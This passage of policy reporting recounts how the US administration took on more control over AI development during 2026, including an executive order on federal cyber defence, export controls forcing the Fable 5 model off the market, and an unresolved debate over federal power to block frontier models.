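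The administration's position was changing too. Its officials had come to office promising to end government control over AI development, but worries about cyberattacks led them to use more of it than Biden's order had. In June, Trump signed an order telling agencies to prioritize defending federal computer systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The same month, the administration used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market.

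When Amodei asked in November for a federal power to block models, Sacks again answered with the accusation of regulatory capture. The accusation no longer seemed to discourage the leaders of the other large AI companies, several of whom were calling for limits of their own. By early December 2026, Congress still hadn't passed a law letting officials stop a frontier model.
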